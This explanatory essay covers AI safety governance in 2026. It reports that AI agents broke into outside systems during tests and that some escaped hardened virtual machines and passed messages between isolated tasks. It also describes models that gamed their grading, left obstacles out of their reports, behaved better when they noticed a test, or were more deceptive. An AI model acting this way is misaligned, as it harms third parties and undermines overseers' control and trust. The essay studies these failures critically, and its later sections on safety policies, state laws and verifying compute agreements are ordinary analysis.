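### The incidents of July to September 2026

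During safety tests that summer, AI models from four American developers entered outsiders' computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In a document that dprkay links to, OpenAI also reported a July 19 breach of its own research infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases involving its Claude models. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models entered another company's systems, and The Indian Express reported that Google confirmed something similar about Gemini in September.

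The safeguards did not keep the models out of other people's systems. The damage was small, but the safeguards don't deserve credit for that, because more capable agents with the same faults could have done much more harm. Amodei wants every frontier developer to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it.

Anthropic published its assessment of its own four cases in September. The company had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models were misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. The four do not include a case that British government testers reported.

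The speed-camera comparison describes a model that behaves well only when it notices a test, and so may do harm after release. Anthropic's finding adds the danger that a model may mistake the real world for a test and do harm because it thinks its actions have no real victims. As developers make simulations more realistic to keep models from noticing tests, models may find it harder to tell when their surroundings are real. They would need to act carefully even when they are fairly sure they are in a test.

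A careful developer with the same staged plan would probably have avoided Anthropic's incidents, since someone could have checked the connection. But developers run many tests, and a company that sets up 10,000 of them and gets 99.9 percent right still gets ten wrong. When four companies have such incidents in one summer, it seems better to expect mistakes than to treat each one as exceptional. A staged plan should therefore include a second barrier that works when someone sets up the first one badly.

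The incidents also count against the assumption, behind many staged plans, that a model can do little harm while only a few people have access to it. The damage happened during tests meant to determine how dangerous the models were. More care would have reduced the risk, but any plan that measures dangerous abilities has to let a model use them somewhere. This supports stronger protection at the research stage, where OpenAI has since concentrated much of its effort, but it does not show that staged safeguards cannot work.

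The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the incidents, which points more clearly to poor management. Basu writes that the story came out during Sam Altman's speech at OpenAI's developer conference, where the company was presenting products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. If the report is right, staff recognised the danger early enough to act on it, as a staged policy requires, and the failure was in how executives responded.

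Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were. Large companies receive many warnings, and journalists report the ones that came true. A fair judgment of the executives depends on how specific the warnings were and how many similar ones did not come true. Even so, if a plan lets managers set a warning aside without explaining their reasons to anyone outside the company, better tests will not fix that weakness.

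### Evidence that safeguards improved

OpenAI reported in November that, in its own tests, its newer models GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most other alignment measures. In two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

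The improvement in workplace tasks is encouraging, but it is hard to interpret because models sometimes recognise tests. Suppose a model acts improperly in 10 percent of the tasks it does not recognise as tests and in none of those it does. If it recognises 20 percent of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 8 percent. If a later model behaves no better but recognises 40 percent of them, the measured rate will fall to 6 percent. Records of ordinary work inside the company would be a useful check, because models are less likely to take that work for a test.

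TasteVal offers some evidence, though its main purpose was not to test safety. Cheating could raise the models' scores, but an automated auditor found none in the final submissions of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.0. Jaffe and Sherburn partly credit careful instructions and tasks designed to be hard to cheat on. The auditor was itself based on Opus 5.5. People confirmed the cases it flagged, so false alarms were unlikely to affect the results, but it could have missed some cheating.

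Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon opportunities to sabotage safety monitoring, and the model did not take them, though in rare cases during training it did try to game its grading. The lack of sabotage is reassuring for the situations Google tested, but less so for a future model that is better at recognising such tests.

Containment has improved at OpenAI since July, but not steadily. The company tightened its controls in August, but a research agent still gained limited internet access in September. Monitors detected this within minutes, and people stopped the work the same day. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, which should prevent more accidents than faster detection would. That rule cannot cover the later stages, when staff need models with internet access.

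Developers have also become more open about their failures. Google published its training mistake when it could have kept it private, which gave other companies a chance to avoid the same one. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures even though they let competitors see where the company stands, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei reports that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. A growing number of published incidents could therefore mean that models are causing more problems, or that companies are looking harder and admitting more of what they find.

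Outsiders still cannot see enough to judge for themselves whether safeguards have kept up. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say where they depended on secret evidence. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Publishing that evidence would have helped outsiders judge the safeguards, but by Anthropic's account it might also have sped up the race.

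## Whether safety promises hold under competition

A safeguard that is ready on time does no good if the developer abandons it when a rival gets ahead. The best-documented case is Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company made in September 2023 and withdrew in February 2026. Anthropic withdrew it because it expected to have to choose between keeping the promise and keeping its place in the race, though no rival had yet forced that choice.

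### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. If tests found that a model was close to the next danger level and the protections for it were not ready, Anthropic would stop training until they were. If a model had already passed that level, staff would lock down its weights and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

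Under a footnote in its policy, Anthropic could relax the requirements for a model if, for example, society's defences against biological attack improved, but not because other companies' models were equally dangerous. The only exception was an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe by building AI recklessly and better AI would help to stop it.

Anthropic presented its commitment to pause as firm. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, described the company's policy as a set of measures it was "unilaterally adopting" and called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part.

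### How the wording changed

Anthropic loosened the policy several times before it withdrew the promise. In October 2024, as Williams and Freund explain, it widened the exception for emergencies to cover cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In March 2025, it stopped promising to define the tests for each danger level before it trained models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, it decided that the security standard did not have to cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its filters. That argument is reasonable, but narrowing the standard in the same month the company had to meet it invites suspicion.

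| | September 2023 | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind | Pause training or delay release | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay in two named cases, and otherwise "strongly consider" a pause |
| A rival is less careful | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards | No promise to wait |
| Anthropic goes ahead anyway | Consult governments and explain publicly where possible | Press the US government to regulate | Publish the reasons and get the board's approval |

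An appendix to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the two named cases. In the first, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

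Neither case covers a close and careless rival, when competition puts the most pressure on a promise. The appendix also leaves Anthropic free to proceed when it cannot tell what its rivals are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which case applies. With four such rivals and an 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have strong evidence about all four only about 41 percent of the time.

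"Highly capable" is a demanding standard too. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably in part because research has been automated. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which comes close to the second condition. But in July Anthropic clarified that progress has to be faster than it used to be, not just faster than it would be without AI.

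Anthropic has promised to explain its decision if it judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high and continues partly because its rivals pose similar risks. It must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to seek regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must both approve the decision. These duties make it harder for Anthropic to proceed quietly, but they do not require it to stop.

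### The reasons, and the charge of breaking a promise

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In its February announcement, Anthropic added that the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to reach the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining those levels loosely, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

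Critics say that Anthropic made an unconditional promise and added the condition when the promise became inconvenient. Some say that employees had assured them the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out, and that people chose jobs partly because of it. The documents support much of this. The 2023 footnote rejects the argument from rivals' behaviour that Anthropic made in 2026. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by describing "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protections, although the company had already widened its exception. Williams and Freund point out that the exception had made the promise conditional in principle, but they also say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that it was binding.

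Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He says he wanted them to make companies build safeguards sooner, give legislators practices to copy and help people agree about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a main aim. He thinks the old policy worked best when it set a hard but achievable target. Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse needed help from teams across the company, and he doubts they would have become as strong without the policy. But he saw no way to protect models against the best-equipped governments within about two years, short of a pause that might last for years. The policy therefore gave staff a reason to argue that a model fell below the threshold.

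Karnofsky also thought that pausing alone in the political climate of early 2026 would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and hire. He believed some of them would see a pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If so, evidence that Anthropic was being careful would not make those rivals careful, whereas in an assurance game it would.

This is a good argument against keeping the promise, but it applied almost as well when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, because it had rivals then too. Karnofsky partly concedes this and wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they came to think that admitting the constraint was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. They still see a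 loss, because a pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that admits to high risk while defending a release will not have the same effect.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

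OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the April 2025 version when it rated Astra as Critical. That version contains the latest published wording of the clause.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks when the danger is misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon will choose the model with the weakest protections, so once a rival has released a poorly protected model, a second may add little danger. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to slightly above the rival's and still meet the condition. This reasoning does not apply to loss of control, because each developer's models can escape independently. If each of five developers ran a 2 percent risk of a disaster, the total risk would be almost 10 percent, and one company's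 carelessness would be no reason for another to accept more risk.

The requirement to announce an adjustment is useful. Anthropic's October 2024 exception and OpenAI's clause both left the original standard in place, so outsiders could have seen if a company departed from it. Under its current policy, Anthropic can go ahead alongside a careless rival without breaking any promise.

### Restraint that cost something

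The best evidence that such a framework can hold is OpenAI's decision in August to pause some reinforcement learning for two weeks and hold back its largest training run. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

The new monitoring may slow OpenAI's training more than the pause did. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computation, and that OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on its most capable models. On the same chips, ten weeks of this training would take about twelve. Over a year, the company would lose the equivalent of two months of this training, about four times as much as it lost in the pause.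 OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

After a research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* notes that the company said this set it back competitively. OpenAI also worked on its containment systems and had its strongest models attack them. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how these agents escaped from hardened virtual machines (isolated simulated computers), found new routes to the internet and passed messages between tasks meant to be separate. These flaws were serious, so finding them before training resumed was probably worth the delay.

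OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on September 28 that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to release the model, but the decision is weaker evidence of restraint than the pauses because customers do not want an agent with those faults either.

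Rivals may have gained a little from OpenAI's delays. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's general ranking on October 28, though only selected users had access to it. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, the same firm ranked it second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, although the company says it is growing rapidly. We can't tell from this where OpenAI would have been without the delays, but it was still competitive six weeks after missing a release.

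Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, also chose to slow down. Nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, it postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, although its policy didn't require it to. A written promise evidently doesn't guarantee a pause and isn't necessary for one. But these delays lasted only weeks, and OpenAI's followed embarrassing failures that had put it under public scrutiny, so they are poor evidence of what either company would do if safety required a year's delay and a rival kept going.

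### The cryptographic findings

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, are withholding their methods, and have restricted access to the findings. They believe the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

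The companies gave up some scientific credit and the chance to show off unreleased models, but they probably lost few sales. Publishing an attack on internet security would have caused them trouble with governments and customers. Since both had made such discoveries, neither gave the other an advantage by staying silent. No rival is known to have gained, though the announcement is too recent to tell whether any will.

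Pausing the research would be a greater sacrifice than withholding the methods. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to stop their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team, but the joint statement announced no such pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues against slowing the research because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Two companies made these discoveries separately, which is some evidence for her view. If other developers can find the methods too, withholding them only gives people time to replace the vulnerable systems, and its value depends on how quickly they do so.

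### What evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic can change its safety policy whenever its board approves, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and it does not have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect. Outsiders who work inside a company can at least report how it uses that freedom.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed showed that even a narrow right to redact can cover a lot of material.

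OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, introduced METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI systems, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The protocol also sets rules for on-site access, disputes, conversations with employees and conflicts of interest.

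Anthropic's scaling policy also provides for public reviews of its risk reports by outsiders. Reviewers' organisations cannot have a financial stake in the company, and reviewers cannot have close relationships with anyone there. Anthropic has to commission a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions, or if the Trust asks for one. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the reports come out every three to six months instead of with each release. A harsh review could therefore arrive after customers have begun using the model.

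None of these evaluators can stop a release. They can make it embarrassing, but only if they can publish in time and with enough detail to persuade people. That embarrassment may matter a good deal to a company that markets itself as careful.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who feel able to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was the job and that the company objected to how it was done. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

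Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. A company can have good reason to protect secrets even from an evaluator it trusts. But other employees don't know all the facts either, and they may decide it is safer to say less. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI's protocol for embedded assessors, which came five weeks later, could reduce that fear if it makes clear what staff may discuss.

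California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks at a frontier developer. The developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with the power to act. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR among these recipients.

### What the state laws can enforce

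The White House accord is voluntary, so for now the binding American rules on frontier safety come mainly from the states. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

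New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and has stronger checks on compliance. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

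All three laws require disclosure, and Illinois also requires an audit, but none lets officials block a release. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state removed that ban before the law took effect.

California's requirement that developers follow their published frameworks could hold a company to a promise to wait, provided the promise is in the document the law covers. The largest developers now keep their legal compliance plans and voluntary commitments in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework, which contains the adjustment clause, sets out OpenAI's own approach and in places goes beyond the law. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework separate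 from its scaling policy. This separation lets a company experiment with ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it misses one, but the company can also break a voluntary promise without necessarily breaking the law.

A company can also amend the legal document, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The fines are small compared with revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

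## Whether rival states could verify and accept limits

California can sue a company that breaks its own safety framework, but no court could stop the United States or China from breaking an agreement to limit AI. Each country would have to be able to detect the other's cheating early enough to respond, and both would need a reason to sign. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same two problems in early 1963, when they tried to ban nuclear tests.

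### Three inspections or seven

Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water were fairly easy to detect from far away. Underground tests were harder, because seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. To settle doubtful cases, inspectors would have to visit the site of the tremor. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and every visit was also an opportunity to spy.

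Suppose 100 tremors a year looked suspicious, ten of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Inspectors would have a 27 percent chance of catching at least one test with three visits and a 53 percent chance with seven. If only one tremor was a secret test, the chances would be 3 and 7 percent. Real inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious sites, but they could not have been certain of catching a test with either three or seven visits.

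The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed that August banned every kind of test except underground ones, the only kind that required inspectors. Both countries continued testing underground for decades.

An AI agreement could easily go the same way. The United States and China might agree on rules for publicly released models, which anyone can examine, and leave out research inside companies, where recursive self-improvement would happen. Cheating would also be easier to hide with AI than with nuclear tests. A weapons programme usually needs many tests, each of which risks exposure, whereas a single secret training run might produce the forbidden model.

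### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous to give

Rivals could save a lot of money by arming less while keeping the same balance of power, yet they rarely agree to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute this to the risks of monitoring. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but monitoring also reveals where a country's forces are and how to attack them, which may put that country in danger.

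A small calculation shows how this can rule out a deal. Let *G* be what a country gains by cheating if nobody notices, *L* what it loses if its rival catches it, and *d* the probability that its rival catches it. Honesty is the better choice if

*d* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 30 and *L* is 70, monitors need a detection rate above 30 percent. With an agreement worth 10 to each country, they can sign only if the access needed for that rate exposes secrets worth less than 10. If *G* rises to 630, the required rate rises to 90 percent, and monitors would need much more access. There may then be no level of access that is both enough to deter cheating and safe to give.

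One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States used United Nations weapons inspections partly to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security forces, and bombed some of those forces in December 1998. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even if he was hiding no weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had an easier task when they capped missile launchers in 1972. Their satellites could already count silos, so the agreement revealed little new to either side.

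AI looks more like the Iraqi case. An inspector who confirms what a data centre is doing might also learn how a company trains its models, what cyber capabilities those models have, or which cooling system a saboteur should attack. According to the editors' introduction to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are closely mixed and often identical.

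Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose something narrower, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable through watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies might join to win government business or keep access to valuable markets. Such standards could help an army tell a military system from a civilian one, but they would do little about a company that secretly used a general model to build its successor, because that work would look civilian and might well be.

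### A rule that countries declare large training runs

Daley considers an agreement more modest than a limit on capability. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and would ban undeclared runs. Both could keep building stronger models, but neither would surprise the other.

National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A technical body run jointly by the two countries would receive a narrow set of authenticated reports on how the chips were used. It would check these reports against lists of chips and other evidence, and ask to visit a site if something did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow. Other countries that had the relevant chips or rented out computing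 power would also have to cooperate.

Daley draws three warnings from arms control and argues that the problems they describe make one another worse. Access that gives more assurance may expose more secrets, but a government that restricts inspectors to protect its secrets leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Better AI tools would help inspectors find signs of cheating, but also help them work out things the agreement was never meant to reveal. From a detailed power record, for example, an analyst might learn when a training run started, how often it failed and perhaps roughly how large it was. Politicians who oppose the agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand more access.

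This is a serious objection to the idea that better monitoring technology will solve the problem by itself. But the cycle need not go on forever. A rule that only provides warning can work with more doubt than a ban can, because a country that complies can continue its own research. Failing to detect one of a rival's training runs would harm that country less than if it had stopped training altogether.

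### How inspectors might find a hidden run

The most basic check is to count chips. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could compare the number produced with the number at declared sites. But small errors would matter. If a country had two million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 95 percent of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for a very large training run. Some would be broken or in storage, but inspectors might not be able to tell which.

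Smuggling makes counting chips harder. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, writes that China produces only about 4 percent as much AI computing power as the United States, and that most of the computing power it uses comes from American chips that it has smuggled in or reaches remotely. Official sales records would miss the smuggled chips, so an agreement might have to begin with an amnesty that let owners declare them without punishment.

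Electricity use is another clue to a hidden training run. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that many companies have used for training, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A site with 100,000 of them would use about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and would be hard to hide from satellites or the grid operator. A site with 10,000 would use about 14 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre or factory, so a cheater could spread a run over ten such sites. Training normally needs very fast connections between chips, but methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo let distant groups of chips train together while exchanging results much less often.

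Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. A tamper-evident log helps because each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a similar method for training. At regular intervals, the chips would record a hash of the model's weights. The hash does not reveal the weights, but it prevents the developer from substituting different ones later. Inspectors would then choose a few intervals, repeat the training for each and check the result against the record.

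Suppose the record has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 1 percent of them. If inspectors repeated 300 intervals chosen at random, they would have a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one false one, and would use only 3 percent of the original computation. Large computers do not repeat such calculations exactly, so inspectors would have to allow small differences, which a cheater might exploit. The method also checks only chips that inspectors know about, so it cannot reveal a second data centre.

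Repeating the training also requires the weights and the training data. Inspectors could repeat it inside a sealed computer that reported only whether the results matched, but each country would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it. The United States and Russia worked on a similar problem with the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002. They designed equipment that would measure a warhead behind a barrier and show a green or red light without revealing the warhead's design, but neither country put the equipment into use.

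Several parts of an AI monitoring system exist, but nobody has shown that they would work against a determined government. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They conclude that states could eventually use these approaches to verify rules on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies have yet to be built or rigorously tested.

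Recent Nvidia chips can already produce a cryptographic statement that they are genuine and are running approved software. *TEE.fail*, an attack published in October 2025, showed why this is not enough. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, researchers read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, extracted secret keys, and could then forge evidence that the server was running protected software. They needed physical access to the machine, which a government that wanted to cheat would have because it would own the building.

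Approaches that rely on people may be the most useful in the near term. A secret run on 100,000 chips would probably involve hundreds of engineers, construction workers and suppliers, any of whom might talk. But China treats whistleblowers much more harshly than the United States does, so American developers would probably be easier to expose. That difference could make an agreement look unfair to China even if the same rules applied to both countries.

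### How better methods weaken a threshold

Suppose the agreement requires countries to declare any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, and a cheater wants to build a model that takes this much computation today. An H100 chip achieves roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that rate, the run would take about 290 days on 100,000 hidden chips and almost eight years on 10,000, so inspectors could safely ignore a site with 10,000 chips.

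This changes if training methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues give.

| Start of the secret run | Operations needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁷ | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| In one year | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 96 days | 2.6 years |
| In two years | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32 days | 11 months |
| In three years | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 11 days | 3.5 months |

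A cheater with only 10,000 chips would finish soonest by waiting about two years to start. It would then finish less than three years from now, compared with almost eight years if it started today with today's methods. The threshold would therefore protect much less than the first calculation suggests. After one year, the run would also need less computation than the threshold, so a country could train the kind of model that takes 10²⁷ operations today without declaring anything or hiding any chips.

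Shorter training runs are also harder to catch. If satellites, spies and whistleblowers together had a 10 percent chance of exposing a site in any month, they would expose a 290-day run about 63 percent of the time and a 32-day run about 10 percent of the time. They would also have some chance of exposing the site while the cheater was building it. But if a run lasted only a few weeks, the rival might not learn of it until the model was finished, when a warning would be much less useful.

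Negotiators had an easier task in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. They argued for years about how to measure Soviet explosions from a distance, but a kiloton was the same in 1990, when the treaty came into force, as it had been in 1974. A limit of 10²⁷ operations, by contrast, allows a stronger model each year. The joint technical body could lower the number regularly, but it would then have to watch many more companies and universities, and progress may come in bursts, as METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss figures suggests.

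A threshold for pretraining would also miss reinforcement learning, which uses most of its computation to generate attempts at tasks. This looks much like answering customers' requests, so a company could claim that a large cluster was only serving users when it was also training the next model. Inspectors might need to examine the work closely to tell the difference.

A declaration rule could still be useful. Honest developers benefit from better methods too, so a secret model that would be exceptional today might be ordinary in three years. The rule could also give early warning of the largest runs, which are likely to produce the strongest models. But it would probably need revising every few years to remain enforceable, and both governments would have to agree to each revision.

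### Whether the leader would sign

Even perfect monitoring would not help if the country in the lead preferred to race. Mahmood argues that two countries have signed strategic arms treaties only when they were already roughly equal, or when one accepted an unfavourable position because it did not expect to win the competition. On this view, no country has signed away its overall advantage in a critical technology, and no two unequal countries have agreed to hold back the weaker one's development.

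The 1963 test ban is a counterexample to the last part of this claim. The United States then had about 28,000 nuclear warheads, roughly six times as many as the Soviet Union. The treaty applied to both countries and left the American lead in place. It also prevented the Soviet Union from testing very large weapons, which were impractical to explode underground. American officials could accept the ban partly because they thought the United States was better at testing underground.

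Under a treaty signed in Washington in 1922, the United States agreed to scrap much of a shipbuilding programme that could have given it the world's largest navy. It accepted equality with Britain, which gave up its long naval supremacy, and Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of them. Japan's decision fits Mahmood's rule, because Japan could not have won a building race. The American decision fits less well, since the United States probably could have won but did not want to pay for it. More than two countries signed, so the case does not disprove a claim about bilateral treaties, but it shows that a leading state may stop when winning costs too much. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan had withdrawn.

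A country with an advantage in one kind of weapon has also agreed to give it up. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. But the two countries were roughly equal overall, so this is weaker evidence about what an overall leader would do.

The historical rule therefore seems too strict. Leading states have signed agreements that preserved most of their lead or spared them an expensive competition. An equal waiting period for new AI models would keep the leading country ahead, so it is closer to those agreements than to a cap that would make the two countries equal.

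Agreement is harder when one country's lead might become permanent. Daley argues that rivals could both want advance warning if neither expects a small lead to last. But if a large enough lead would give one country a decisive and lasting advantage, warning the other country would weaken that advantage. The country behind might welcome the agreement, but the leader would have no reason to join. In the earlier calculation, *G*, the gain from cheating, would then be so large that no practical amount of monitoring could deter cheating.

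James Fearon, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI would give its owner such an advantage over a nuclear power. A country could never realistically test a first strike that had to destroy every enemy weapon. Its rival could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably, disconnect important systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a country with far better AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon is right, the leader has less to gain by racing on and the country behind has less reason to fear signing. But both governments would have to believe this, because, as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume, leaders act on what they expect a technology to do, correctly or not.

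### The American lead and the plan to widen it

Mahmood cites estimates that American developers are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that China might need about six months to catch up if the United States paused. The size of the lead depends on what one compares. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If American companies keep their strongest models private, comparing released models may understate their lead.

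Mahmood reports that some American policymakers want to extend America's AI lead to as much as two years before they negotiate with China. They would close the gaps in export controls to persuade Chinese leaders that a deal now is better than a more lopsided one later. The Commerce Department took a step in this direction in November 2026, when it placed new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres.

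There is some sense in negotiating from strength, but the plan would take a long time. If the lead is now *L*₁ months, the goal is *L*₂ months, and China advances at a fraction *v* of the American speed, the United States will reach its goal after

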